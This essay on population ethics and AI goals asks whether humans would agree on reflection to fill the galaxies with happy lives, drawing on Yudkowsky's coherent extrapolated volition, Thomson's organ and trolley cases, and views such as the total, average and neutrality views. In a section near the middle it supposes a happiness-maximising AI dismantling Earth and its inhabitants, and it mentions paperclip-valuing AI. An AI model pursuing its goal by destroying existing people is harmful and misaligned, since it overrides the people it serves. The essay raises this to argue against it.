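# Would humans agree, on reflection, about what a future AI should do with the universe?

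## What is the question, and what does it mean to agree on reflection?

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether a surgeon should kill one patient to transplant his organs into five others who will die without them, and they still disagree. A very capable artificial intelligence (AI) that controlled the matter and energy beyond Earth could fill distant galaxies with happy lives or leave them empty. No AI can settle space yet, but whoever builds one that can will have to give it a goal, and that goal may fix which it does for a very long time.

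According to one argument, people who disagree about the surgeon would still agree about the galaxies, at least once they had learned the relevant facts and thought hard about what they care about. If so, an AI could act on the human answer about the galaxies while the question about the surgeon stayed open. How much this would achieve depends on what "agree" means, because some kinds of agreement are much easier to reach than others.

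### The two options and their scale

*Tiling* means using nearly all reachable matter to support one repeated kind of thing, in this case happy lives. The *barren option* means leaving the reachable universe beyond Earth without minds, though people on Earth might still flourish.

Early uses of "tile" described disasters. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that an AI trained to make humans smile might cover the solar system in tiny smiley faces. Tiling the universe with happy lives would be better, but it might not be anyone's ideal. The essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* grades a future in which the reachable universe is tiled with lives about as good as that of a fairly happy person in 2022 as "Pretty Good", which is better than an empty universe but worse than even a weak utopia.

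The philosopher Nick Bostrom has done the most to quantify the stakes. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) argues that very advanced technology could sustain a very large population of happy people in the accessible universe, and that every year of delay therefore means fewer lives worth living. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in his later book *Superintelligence*, the resources humanity could ultimately reach would support at least about 10⁸⁵ computational operations. That is the equivalent of 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives, which a computer runs by reproducing the workings of a brain. Each life would get 10²⁷ operations, or roughly 3 × 10¹⁷ per second over a hundred years.

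The estimate depends on two large assumptions. One is that a mind on a computer can be a life in the sense that matters. Bostrom thinks we should accept this, and he says that doing so raises the number of possible human-like beings by many orders of magnitude. The other is that somebody succeeds in settling space. Bostrom thinks humanity's present abilities would already be enough for an actor that was patient, internally coordinated, careful about existential risks and free of opponents, though humanity is plainly not such an actor. One member of the reading group rejected the calculation altogether, arguing that if settlement were this feasible, any surviving alien society in our galaxy would have done it already and we should have noticed. That is a fair worry about how easy settlement is, but it doesn't apply if there are no such societies nearby.

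Even if the figure is a trillion trillion times too high, the true number would be 10³⁴ lives, still far more than the roughly 8 × 10⁹ people alive today.

However, the number of possible lives does not by itself give us a reason to create them. The surgeon's six patients already exist, and the dispute is about what he may do to one of them, whereas the people in the tiled galaxies would exist under only one of the options. *Population ethics* compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Many views within it hold that creating a sufficiently happy life is good, but others do not. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, observes that wronged groups have often driven moral progress by speaking up for themselves, but people who don't exist can't complain about their nonexistence.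 That corrective would be missing if humanity left the galaxies empty by mistake.

### What a person would value on reflection

The argument is about people's *idealised values*, not whether they would agree if polled today. A person's idealised values are what they would value after learning the relevant facts, removing inconsistencies and reflecting in the way they endorse.

The part about facts is the easiest to see. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box A, but giving it to him would not help him. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things that an AI might follow, including a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences and ideal preferences. Fred's ideal preference is for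 box B, even though his instruction was to hand over box A. Idealised values are closest to the ideal preferences on Gabriel's list.

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, illustrates inconsistent preferences with someone who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No ranking of the three toppings fits these preferences. If the person were shown the inconsistency and asked what to do about it, their answer might depend on how it was explained.

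Reflection in the way a person endorses is harder to pin down. In another of Yudkowsky's cases, Fred decides to kill Steve. He says Steve must be stopped because he hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of Fred's hatred for him. Fred also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky uses Fred's own standard to conclude that Fred doesn't, in the relevant sense, want to kill Steve. But people's standards differ. Some trust long argument, while others trust scripture or the gut feeling that survives the argument. The definition of idealised values lets each person reflect by their own standards, but it doesn't guarantee that they will agree.

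It also doesn't guarantee that people would recognise the result as theirs. Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a person's idealised wish to that person as they are now. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, agreement would take extended education and argument, and at long distance the wish would be incomprehensible to them. Fred's preference for box B is a short-distance case. A considered view about 10⁵⁸ possible lives is probably more distant for most people, who have never had a reason to form one.

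### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's proposal for AI, *coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV), builds on these ideas. Under CEV, an AI would act on what humans would want if they knew more and thought longer, where those wishes agree. "Volition" is his word for what someone wants in the sense that Fred wants box B, and "extrapolated" means that the AI works out this volition from a model of the person's mind.

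The AI would extrapolate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster or better, and were more the people they wish they were. It would also model them growing up further together, because people shape one another's views and someone who reflected in isolation would be a poor guide. It would count only the desires that people would want it to count.

The input comes from every living human, about six billion people in 2004, and the programmers get no larger vote than anyone else. Yudkowsky saw that including everyone raises problems. A six-month-old baby has no wish to become an adult human, so extrapolating the baby's mind in isolation might produce something very strange. This is one of his reasons for starting from the population as a whole. He leaves the extrapolated humans to decide whether chimpanzees should count.

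The word "coherent" means the AI should act only where people's extrapolated wishes largely agree. In Arbital's example, nearly all extrapolated humans might want not to be turned into paperclips but disagree about the best pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings alone. Much of the argument about space is over whether extrapolated humans would agree on the choice between galaxies full of happy beings and empty ones, as they might about paperclips, or disagree, as they might about toppings.

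In the 2004 essay, coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A weak and confused preference in 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one in 10 per cent. Preventing something also takes less consensus than steering the future towards one specific result, so a plan to fill the galaxies with a particular kind of life would need a great deal of agreement. Before he had finished the essay, though, Yudkowsky demoted these rules to features that humanity might or might not choose later. He meant CEV as a first step, a way for an AI to ask what humanity would like to have in its place, rather than as a blueprint for the future.

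He also allowed that the exercise might fail, for example because humanity, in the relevant sense, wants nothing coherent at all, and he was firm that an AI must not force an answer in that case. Arbital treats this as less of a problem. It proposes that the AI ignore the places where wishes fail to cohere, and adds that if they seem to fail everywhere, the designers have probably chosen a silly way of working out what people want. That seems reasonable for whether to turn everything into paperclips, where almost any sensible method should find agreement, but it is less reassuring for what to do with the galaxies, because nobody knows beforehand what a sensible method would find.

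### Three strengths of agreement

The claim that humans would agree on reflection can mean any of three things. The weakest is that they would *agree on the verdict* between two given outcomes, ranking them the same way even if their reasons differed. A stronger claim is that they would *agree on values*, ranking all outcomes the same way and agreeing on how much better one is than another. The strongest is that they would agree on the correct values and act on them.

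The first can hold while the second fails. Suppose Ana and Ben have both finished reflecting. Ana cares only about the total amount of happiness. Ben cares mostly about variety and achievement, and a little about plain bliss. They score three futures for space as follows.

| Future | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Barren | 0 | 0 |
| Tiled with identical blissful lives | 100 | 1 |
| A varied civilisation with art, friendship and some hardship | 10 | 100 |

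Each column uses that person's own scale, so Ana's 100 and Ben's 100 don't measure the same thing. They agree that the tiled future is better than the barren one, but disagree about which future is best. If an AI tiled the galaxies because of that agreement, Ana would get everything she hoped for, while Ben would get a hundredth of what he hoped for.

This gap widens as the number of options grows. With three futures there are three pairs to compare, and Ana and Ben agree on two of them. If there were a thousand futures and both put the barren one last, they would agree on the 999 comparisons that involve it but could disagree on all the other 498,501.

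Two people can rank futures in the same order without sharing the same values. Suppose Ben adopts Ana's ranking, with the tiled future now on top, but scores the barren future 0, the varied civilisation 90 and the tiled future 100. Each of them can have either the varied civilisation for certain or a coin toss between the tiled future and the barren one. The toss is worth 50 to both. Ana, who scores the varied civilisation at only 10, takes the toss, but Ben prefers the certain 90. Real decisions about space would involve risks of this kind, so two people with identical rankings could still want an AI to do opposite things.

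In its essay, Forethought calls the strongest claim "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". It means that, if nothing major stood in the way, most of the people who hold power would correctly work out which futures are good and care enough to act on the answer. They must be motivated to do whatever is best. Someone who gives money to the poor because she believes this is best has that motivation only if she would switch if she learned that something else was better. If there are no moral facts independent of what people think, "accurate" can only mean something like "what my own idealised self would endorse", and each person will then have a separate standard of accuracy.

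People who agree on values will also agree on every verdict, but people can agree on a verdict without sharing values, as Ana and Ben do. A whole population could also share one set of values and be wrong, or be right and not act on it. Forethought argues that the strongest kind of convergence is unlikely even in good conditions, but this gives little reason to doubt the weakest claim. Forethought thinks a near-best future is a narrow target, which people could miss by disagreeing about a single important matter, whereas preferring happy lives to emptiness requires them to agree on only one comparison.

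### Whose agreement

The claim is only about humans. Forethought distinguishes the possibility that humans, aliens and AIs would all reach the same ethical views from the possibility that only beings with similar starting points would. The argument about space needs only the second. An AI that wanted only paperclips could learn every fact, remove every inconsistency in its views and reflect for a million years, and still prefer paperclips to happy people. This would not be a counterexample to a claim about human values, because the AI did not share the human starting point.

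Even if humans would agree on reflection, their agreement would make no difference to the galaxies if the AI controlling them pursued some other goal. Arbital presents coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a target for developers who are extremely confident that they can align a very advanced AI with something so complicated, and it advises against trying this with the first such system anyone builds.

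## Why might the choice about space be easier than the choice about organs?

The argument that people would agree about the galaxies depends on a contrast with the surgeon's choice. Nobody seems to have published it in one place, so the steps below are reconstructed from claims that several writers have made separately.

1. Most of what could be good or bad about the future depends on what happens to the resources beyond Earth.
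2. The choice between filling them with happy lives and leaving them empty lacks the features that make the organ case hard.
3. Reflection removes mistakes and inconsistencies, and once they are gone no strong value remains on the side of emptiness.
4. So people's idealised values would agree that the happy lives are better.
5. So the cases on which people would still disagree, such as the surgeon's, matter little to how the future goes.

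Bostrom's numbers support step 1, at least for anyone who thinks more happy lives are better than fewer. Step 3 is the most open to challenge, because some moral views are indifferent between the two options or prefer the empty one, and people may still hold those views after reflection. Step 2 is harder to check than it sounds, because philosophers disagree about what makes the organ case hard.

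### What makes the organ case hard

The best-known version comes from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*. A surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for his yearly check-up. The surgeon asks the man for his organs, and he replies, "Sorry. I deeply sympathize, but no." May the surgeon cut him up anyway?

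Everybody Thomson asked said no. Those who disagree are mainly consequentialists, who hold that the right act is whichever has the best results. Most people find their own verdict hard to explain, because they give the opposite answer about a runaway trolley. Its brakes have failed, five workmen are on the track ahead, and the driver can save them only by turning onto a side track, where he will kill one person. Everybody Thomson asked said he may turn. In both cases, one person dies and five are saved.

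Philippa Foot, the philosopher who drew attention to the puzzle, explained it by the difference between killing and letting die. The driver will kill somebody whatever he does, so he may as well kill one rather than five. A surgeon who doesn't operate only lets five people die, which is less bad than killing one. Thomson tested this explanation by replacing the driver with a passer-by who can throw a switch. She kills one person if she throws it and lets five die if she does nothing. Thomson thought she may throw it, in which case killing one can't always be worse than letting five die.

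In another version of Thomson's case, the surgeon had poisoned the five patients because they had named him in their wills, and he now repents. If they die, he will have murdered five people, but operating would reduce that to one. Thomson still thought the surgeon must not operate.

Another explanation is that the surgeon would use the young man as a means. Thomson's test for this is whether the agent could still have saved the five if the one person had vanished just beforehand. The passer-by could have, but the surgeon couldn't. In another version of the trolley case, though, the side track loops back towards the five, and the trolley will miss them only because it hits a very large man and stops. The passer-by then needs the man to be there, just as the surgeon needs his patient. Thomson didn't believe an extra bit of track could make a major moral difference, so she thought the passer-by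 may still throw the switch.

A case of Foot's raises the opposite problem. A hospital can save five patients by making a certain gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. The hospital doesn't need the sixth patient for anything, yet Thomson thought it clearly may not make the gas.

Thomson's own explanation is that rights take priority over a mere gain in total welfare. The passer-by redirects an existing threat from five people to one, and turning a trolley doesn't in itself violate anyone's rights. The surgeon creates a new threat to someone who was safe, and cutting a person open without his consent violates his rights even if he survives. This account fits most people's verdicts but doesn't fully explain them. Thomson admitted that she didn't find it clear why morality should make an exception for redirecting threats.

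### What is missing from an empty galaxy

In the organ case, somebody who already exists will die whatever the surgeon does. Filling an uninhabited galaxy kills nobody, and leaving it empty lets nobody die. This only partly supports the idea that the choice about space is easier, because the space case lacks both the young man, who was the reason not to act, and the five patients, who were the reason to act. The patients want to live and would lose something by dying, whereas an empty galaxy has nobody in it to rescue. If the happiness a person would have is no reason to create them, as some philosophers think, then the choice involves no hard conflict but has no obvious answer either.

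Settling space also doesn't require using anyone as a means, since the materials are rock and gas. The self-copying probes that do the settling are a possible exception. In the comments on a 2012 blog post about space settlement, a reader asked whether such probes might be sentient, and whether one that ran out of energy might feel something like death by starvation. The reply was that probes would be mostly fuel, engines and shielding, with little room for computation, so the happy lives at the end would far outweigh whatever the probes suffered. That may be true, but someone who thinks a surgeon may not sacrifice one patient to save five has no reason to accept the same reasoning about probes. It would be better to build probes that can't suffer.

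People also react strongly to an identifiable victim, such as the young man. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the five patients are identifiable too. Reflection might also weaken this reaction. *Notes on the possibility of moral progress* describes Alice, who can either give money to one identified person or spend the same amount helping that person and several others without ever learning who that person was. Surely she would prefer to help them all. In the choice about space, nobody on either side is identifiable, so this bias doesn't arise.

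If surgeons killed healthy visitors for their organs, people would also lose trust in doctors and stop going for check-ups. In his blog post *Savulescu's Epidemic*, Richard Chappell (2013) treats this fear of doctors as a distraction, because it affects our judgement of the case even when the example isn't meant to include it. No such fear could arise in an uninhabited galaxy. People on Earth might well lose trust in whoever controlled the AI if it settled the galaxies without asking them, but they could object just as strongly if it closed the galaxies to settlement without asking.

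Thomson's account of rights applies easily to the choice about space. An action can violate a right only if someone holds that right, and no one lives in the galaxies an AI might use. This would change if an alien civilisation lived there, or if people on Earth had a fair claim to a share of them.

Step 2 is broadly correct, but some of the contrast arises because we ask what the surgeon may do, whereas we ask which outcome would be better for the galaxies. Suppose the young man dies in a road accident on his way to the clinic, and his organs save the five. Most people who would forbid the operation could still say that this is a better outcome than his arriving safely and the five dying. Thomson wrote that knowing which act is worse doesn't settle what it is permissible to do. The organ case becomes much easier if we ask only which outcome is better, and the space case becomes harder if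 we ask whether one company or government may fill the galaxies, permanently, without the consent of everyone else alive.

### Larger stakes

Few lives are at stake in the organ case. Some people who would refuse to kill one person to save five would accept it to save a much larger number, so constraints on killing might matter less than one would expect in a choice as large as the one about space.

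The philosopher Julian Savulescu's epidemic case, which Chappell discusses, is a good test. An illness makes everyone who catches it unconscious, and only one in six will recover. A day after people fall ill, doctors can identify which of them produce the antibodies needed for survival. Extracting one such patient's blood kills the patient but yields enough antibodies to save five others. The authorities can either do nothing or adopt a policy of extraction for the whole population, which would kill the one in six who would have recovered and save everyone else.

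As in the organ case, the doctors kill one person to save five, and they use the person they kill just as directly. Yet Chappell found extraction clearly preferable. Before the epidemic strikes, nobody knows who will have the antibodies, so the policy raises each person's chance of survival from one in six to five in six. Chappell argued that everyone would be rational to vote for it in advance, and that those who turned out to have the antibodies would be guilty of special pleading if they then backed out.

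One of Chappell's readers, Doug, thought the answer depended on the size of the population. If only six people existed and he had to kill one of them himself, he thought he should let the other five die. If there were six billion and he were the dictator in charge, he thought he should kill one billion to save five billion. This puzzled Chappell, since one would expect a billion killings to be a billion times as bad as one. Threshold views usually permit killing one person when it saves enough others, but here each killing still saves only five. Doug suggested that the special badness of being a killer doesn't grow in proportion to the number of killings, because once he has started killing people to save others, further killings matter mostly for the deaths they cause.

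Other readers wouldn't change their minds. One said he would refuse to take part in extraction unless he faced something like a credible threat of execution, and that even then he would consider himself seriously at fault for giving in. He felt much the same when he imagined one death saving 60 or 600 people. He didn't object to a voluntary scheme in which those who stayed out would avoid the risk but not get the cure. Another reader pointed out that someone can prefer a policy while believing that nobody has the right to impose it.

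In *How Far Does the Five-Organ Hypothetical Get Us?*, the economist Bryan Caplan is convinced that the doctor who kills one to save five does wrong, but he says that he might change his mind if the ratio were higher, and that most people do. He adds that the real world is so uncertain that we can seldom reasonably expect breaking an ordinary moral rule to do more than five times as much good as harm.

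I don't think these exchanges prove anything about what most people would decide, since they come from a few people who enjoy arguing about ethics.

They do show that raising the stakes changes some people's judgments but not others'. This difference matters a great deal if somebody is in the way, but hardly at all for an uninhabited galaxy, where there is no constraint for the stakes to override.

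### Reasons to expect a shared answer

Even if nothing makes the choice hard, people still need some reason to agree. The simplest is that nearly everyone thinks happiness is good. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on something like this in *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that humanity, if it survives, "would presumably choose a long-term future that includes consciousness", along with happiness and people who care about one another. They don't argue for this at length.

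They worry most about what happens if humans don't get to choose. They think the most efficient ways of thinking probably don't need consciousness, so the far future will contain happy minds only if something powerful wants them to exist. They think a superintelligent AI is significantly less than 50 per cent likely to care about consciousness, and even less likely to care about happy experiences.

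Yudkowsky and Soares say that galaxies tiled with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure would probably be an "incomprehensible tragedy" compared with the richer future we could have had. They support happy lives over a wasteland, but they would disagree strongly with anyone who thought any happy life would do.

Agreement that happiness is good might also be shallower than it looks. Forethought concludes that today's wide agreement on goods such as health, wealth and autonomy supports only limited convergence. A missionary and a playboy both want money, but they might not build the same world with it. Happiness is a better basis for convergence, because people want it for its own sake as well as for what it helps them do. But they mostly want existing people to be happy, and not everyone wants there to be more happy people.

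Forethought also notes that some moral disagreements are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Some opposition to settling space likewise depends partly on predictions. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) argues that space colonisation is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it. Someone could accept that forecast and still prefer galaxies of reliably happy people to empty ones. Others would prefer empty galaxies even if the happiness were guaranteed, and more facts wouldn't change their minds.

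A second reason for optimism, the size of the gap between the options, is weaker than it sounds. Size can outweigh a fixed expense, such as launching the first probes, but not a consideration that grows just as fast. Suppose Carla values an untouched galaxy at 3 and a galaxy of happy people at 2, because she thinks wild places are better left alone. She prefers one untouched galaxy by a margin of 1 and a billion untouched galaxies by a margin of a billion, so the larger the universe, the more she objects to filling it.

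A better reason is that filling space with happy lives requires people to give up very little. Most of what people want for themselves concerns their own lives, families and countries, which need very little of the reachable matter. People who want to use the rest for something else lose nothing by preferring happy lives to emptiness, because the barren option would leave it unused too. Only people who value the emptiness itself, or object to the lives, lose anything. Even someone who cares only slightly about distant strangers would therefore choose to create them, if they thought it even a little good and had to give up nothing.

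In *Spreading happiness to the stars seems little harder than just spreading*, Carl Shulman (2012) imagines two civilisations that start colonising space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would do almost exactly as well as the Locusts, because they can also expand at close to top speed and wait to create happy lives until they have reached the most distant galaxies they can get to.

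A probe already needs an AI, navigation data and a vast store of technical knowledge, so instructions to create welfare later might add only one part in a billion to its data, which is itself a small part of its mass. Shulman suggests the instructions might slow travel by only a trillionth, so that when the Locusts had gone 10 billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be about a hundredth of a light-year behind. The expansion of the universe puts all but the nearest few billion light-years out of reach, so the race would end long before this lag mattered. In an infinite universe without that limit, the faster probes would eventually surround the slower ones. Error-correcting codes could keep the instructions from mutating on the way.

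Shulman was answering the economist Robin Hanson, who worried that colonists would burn up the "cosmic commons". Hanson replied that Shulman's plan needs a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman responded that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human with that much patience. Another reader worried that the Eudaimonians might have to use their resources for defence. Even if Shulman is right about all of this, he shows that wanting happy lives barely slows a civilisation that is expanding anyway, not that a civilisation with no wish to expand should start, or that little would be lost by using galaxies for happy lives instead of something else.

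Another argument is that people have fewer ways to disagree about very abstract things. One person wants to play chess on Sunday and another wants to play football, but both want an enjoyable Sunday. As descriptions get more general, more wishes fit the same description. At the level of whole galaxies, perhaps nearly everyone's wishes amount to a wish for flourishing.

People have fewer ways to disagree about two futures than about ten. Ten futures can be ranked in 3,628,800 different orders, and two futures in only two. If two people ranked futures at random, they would agree on a full ranking of ten about once in 3.6 million tries, but on a single pair half the time. We can't infer from this that people will agree, much less which future they will prefer.

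Abstract descriptions can also hide disagreement. Everyone would choose a good universe over a bad one, but that doesn't help an AI if they disagree about which universes are good. "Happy lives" is more specific than "good", and everyone knows what a barren galaxy is, but Ana and Ben would picture very different happy lives. The counting argument is therefore the weakest of the four reasons, and the strongest is how little people would give up by filling space.

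### Where the organ problem comes back

All of this assumes that the galaxies are empty and that Earth is left alone. An AI whose only goal was to create as much happiness as possible would have no reason to spare Earth. It could take apart the planet, along with the people and animals on it, and use the material to support a larger number of happier beings. One commenter on Shulman's post thought that this made the classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total happiness, a greater threat to intelligent life than someone who cares only about ending suffering. The utilitarian would have to keep going after all suffering had ended, until everything was as blissful as possible.

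This would be the organ case again, with about eight billion people in the young man's position. It most closely resembles Foot's hospital, because the AI wouldn't need anyone on Earth to exist for its plan to work, and they would be in the way. Thomson's exception for redirecting threats wouldn't apply, since nothing threatens the people the AI would create. In one respect the AI would have a worse excuse than the surgeon, because his five patients already exist and will die without his help.

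A threshold like Caplan's offers little protection here. If the reachable universe could support 10⁵⁸ lives, then killing everyone on Earth to create them would mean about 10⁴⁸ new lives for each death. Someone who counts possible people the same as existing people, and thinks constraints give way when the stakes are high enough, would have to think hard about accepting that trade, while anyone who thinks constraints never give way, or that creating people can't make up for killing them, would refuse it.

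Nobody should need to make that trade. The surgeon can't save his five patients without the young man's organs, but an AI could spare Earth and still fill almost everything else. Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that Earth can affect at most a few billion galaxies. If there are two billion, each with a billion stars, leaving the solar system alone would give up less than one part in a billion billion. Even someone who cared only about the total should accept that loss to get everyone else's agreement. The proposal with a good chance of general agreement is therefore to fill uninhabited space and leave existing beings alone. An AI's goal would need to include both parts.

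Another problem with step 5 of the argument is that it treats the organ case as a small, local matter, but a settled universe would have its own versions of it. People living on computers might need memory or energy that others were using, and someone would have to decide whether to delete one of them to keep five running. If only one life in a million depended on such a decision, that would be 10⁵² lives, so the surgeon's question would still be important after people agreed to fill the galaxies.

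## Which moral views prefer happy lives to empty space?

For people to agree, on reflection, about what to do with the galaxies, nearly everyone would have to think that adding happy people makes the universe better. Philosophers who work on population ethics disagree about this. Some views imply that it does, others that it makes no difference, and a few that an empty galaxy is better than one with happy people in it.

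To compare these views, suppose ten billion people live on Earth at welfare 10, whatever the AI does. The AI can leave the rest of the universe barren or create 10¹⁵ more people there at welfare 5. Welfare measures how good a whole life is for the person who lives it, and a life below zero isn't worth living. The new lives would therefore be good, though only half as good as those on Earth.

### Total, average and critical level

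On the *total view*, the value of an outcome is the number of people multiplied by their average welfare. The barren option scores 10¹¹ and the filled universe about 5 × 10¹⁵, which is 50,000 times as much. In *Population axiology*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves gives the natural reason for this view, which is that lives worth living are good, so more of them is better. Nobody on Earth loses anything, and the new people are presumably glad to be alive.

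Enough barely tolerable lives also add up to a large total. If the AI instead created 10¹⁸ people at welfare 0.01, their total welfare would be 10¹⁶, twice that of the 10¹⁵ people at welfare 5. Philosophers call this the *Repugnant Conclusion*. Some, including Torbjörn Tännsjö and Michael Huemer, argue that our dislike of it comes from bias.

The *average view* avoids this problem by ranking outcomes by average welfare, regardless of how many people exist. It favours the barren option, because filling the galaxies would reduce the average from 10 to about 5. But adding a billion people in torment, at welfare −20, would only reduce the average to about 7.3. The view therefore has the strange implication that creating a billion tormented people would be better than creating 10¹⁵ happy ones. Philosophers call this kind of implication the *Sadistic Conclusion*.

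Whether the average view favours filling the galaxies also depends on who else exists, because the average covers everyone who ever lives, including people in the past and any beings in distant parts of the universe. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that if enough such beings exist, many views of this kind have nearly the same implications as views that add up a value for each life. Suppose that 10²⁰ beings live elsewhere at an average welfare of 1. Adding 10¹⁵ people at welfare 5 would then raise the overall average from about 1 to 1.00004, so the average view would favour filling the galaxies.

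*Variable value* views compromise by multiplying average welfare by a factor that grows with the population but levels off towards a ceiling, so extra people matter a great deal in a small population but hardly at all in a huge one. Filling the galaxies halves the average, so it is an improvement only if it more than doubles this factor. If ten billion people already bring the factor past half its ceiling, no number of people at welfare 5 could make the filled universe better.

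The philosopher Ted Sider devised a view on which adding happy people never makes things worse and the Repugnant Conclusion doesn't follow. It gives the most weight to the happiest person and progressively less to each person below. The drawback is that taking 40 units of welfare from Jim, who has 100, and giving them to Bob, who has 20, makes the outcome worse. Sider didn't believe this view and only wanted to show that such a view was possible.

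*Critical-level* views subtract a fixed amount from each person's welfare before adding up the results. With a critical level of 2, each new person at welfare 5 contributes 3, so filling the galaxies improves things by 3 × 10¹⁵. With a critical level of 6, each contributes −1, so leaving the galaxies barren is better by 10¹⁵. Like the total view, these views judge each new life by how good it is, regardless of how many other people there are. But a low critical level implies something close to the Repugnant Conclusion, and a high one implies the Sadistic Conclusion. At a level of 6, a billion people at welfare −20 would subtract only 2.6 × 10¹⁰, so creating them would again be better than creating the 10¹⁵ happy people.

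Much of this disagreement would disappear if the new lives were better. With welfare 12 rather than 5, they would raise both total and average welfare and exceed both critical levels. An AI capable of settling galaxies might well be able to create such lives.

Every view of this kind faces serious objections, and Greaves explains why. Several philosophers have proved *impossibility theorems*, each of which shows that no ranking of outcomes can meet all of a set of conditions that seem hard to deny. Each theorem assumes that we should avoid the Repugnant Conclusion or something close to it, so anyone who accepts that conclusion can reject a condition of every theorem. Everyone else has to give up some other condition that initially seemed compelling. People who reflect carefully might give up different conditions, so careful reflection alone doesn't guarantee agreement.

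### Neutrality about new people

The philosopher Jan Narveson denied that we have any reason to add people for the sake of their happiness. In 1973 he wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." On the *neutrality view*, adding a happy person makes an outcome neither better nor worse.

In *Should We Value Population?*, Broome (2005) shares this intuition and argues that it affects practical decisions. When economists estimate the value of safer roads, they count the people whose lives the roads will save, but not the children and grandchildren those people will have. Crowding doesn't fully explain this omission, because people who are already alive use resources too, and we still work hard to keep them alive.

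Yet Broome concludes that the intuition is false. Suppose neutral means *equally good*. Then a universe with 10¹⁵ extra people at welfare 5 would be exactly as good as the barren one, and so would a universe with the same people at welfare 8. The two filled universes would therefore be equally good. But the second is plainly better, because it is better for 10¹⁵ people and worse for nobody.

A defender can reply that "neutral" means *incomparable*, meaning that neither outcome is better and they aren't equally good. Broome illustrates this with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between looking after his mother and joining the Free French Forces. Neither choice was clearly better, but they weren't equally good. We can make this precise with a range of critical levels, say from 0 to 10, and call one outcome better than another only if it is better at every level in the range. Filling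 the galaxies is better than leaving them empty at a level of 2 but worse at a level of 6, so on this view the two outcomes are incomparable.

This avoids the contradiction but leads to another problem. Compare three outcomes:

- **Barren:** the people on Earth have welfare 10, and nobody else exists.
- **Filled:** the people on Earth still have 10, and 10¹⁵ others have 5.
- **Filled at a cost:** the people on Earth have 7, and the same 10¹⁵ others have 6.

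The costly outcome is surely better than the filled one, since 10¹⁵ worse-off people gain 1 each while ten billion better-off people lose 3 each. On the neutrality view, the filled outcome is not worse than the barren one, so the costly outcome is not worse than the barren one either. But the costly outcome differs from the barren one only in that everyone on Earth is worse off, which is bad, and new people exist, which is supposedly neutral. Together, those changes should make things worse. Broome calls this neutrality "greedy" because the supposedly neutral addition cancels out the harm.

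Broome worries that greedy neutrality would make almost every large decision impossible to assess. Global warming will kill tens of millions of people, but it will also change how many people are ever born. If neutrality is greedy, this change could cancel out the badness of the deaths, so we couldn't call global warming bad. The problem gets worse the more two populations differ in size, and few choices would change the population as much as settling the galaxies.

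Broome concludes that there can be at most one neutral level of welfare, and that adding a life above it makes the world better while adding one below it makes the world worse. He doesn't claim to know whether a life at welfare 5 is above that level. He allows that a narrower intuition might survive, that a couple who could improve the world by having a child do nothing wrong if they choose not to. Someone who accepted this could agree that galaxies full of happy lives are better than empty ones without thinking that anyone ought to fill them.

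Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the intuition of neutrality*, defends the intuition of neutrality, which Broome rejects. He argues that its greediness is acceptable, and that two outcomes can be incomparable because preferring either one is permissible. If he is right, two people could know every fact, reason without error and still permissibly disagree about whether to fill the galaxies with happy lives.

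Other attempts to make sense of neutrality have worse implications. *Presentism* counts only the people who exist now, so it implies that galaxies of future bliss are no better than galaxies of future torment. The philosopher David Heyd defends a more radical form of incomparability, which implies that we can't rank any two outcomes in which different people exist, and so that filling the galaxies with torment would be no worse than leaving them empty.

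Harm-minimising views count a person as harmed if they could have been better off in another available outcome. If the AI's only options are empty space and lives at welfare 5, nobody is harmed either way and the two options are equally good. But if the AI could also have given the same people welfare 8, creating them at 5 harms each of them by 3, and empty space is better. An AI that could design minds could nearly always make them happier, so on these views it would have a reason not to create even very good lives.

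### The procreation asymmetry

Almost everyone objects to creating people who will suffer terribly. In *Making people happy, not making happy people*, Frick (2014) defends the *procreation asymmetry*, the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create a life worse than non-existence, but no reason to create a life just because it would be worth living.

Philosophers have found it hard to explain why both halves of the procreation asymmetry should be true. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, argues that our reasons to benefit people are conditional on their existence. He compares this to promising. If you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it, but you have no reason to make promises just so that more promises are kept. You do have a reason not to make a promise you know you would break. Similarly, if someone exists, we have a reason to make their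 life go well, but this gives us no reason to create them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, think this account is more plausible than earlier ones but have reservations about it.

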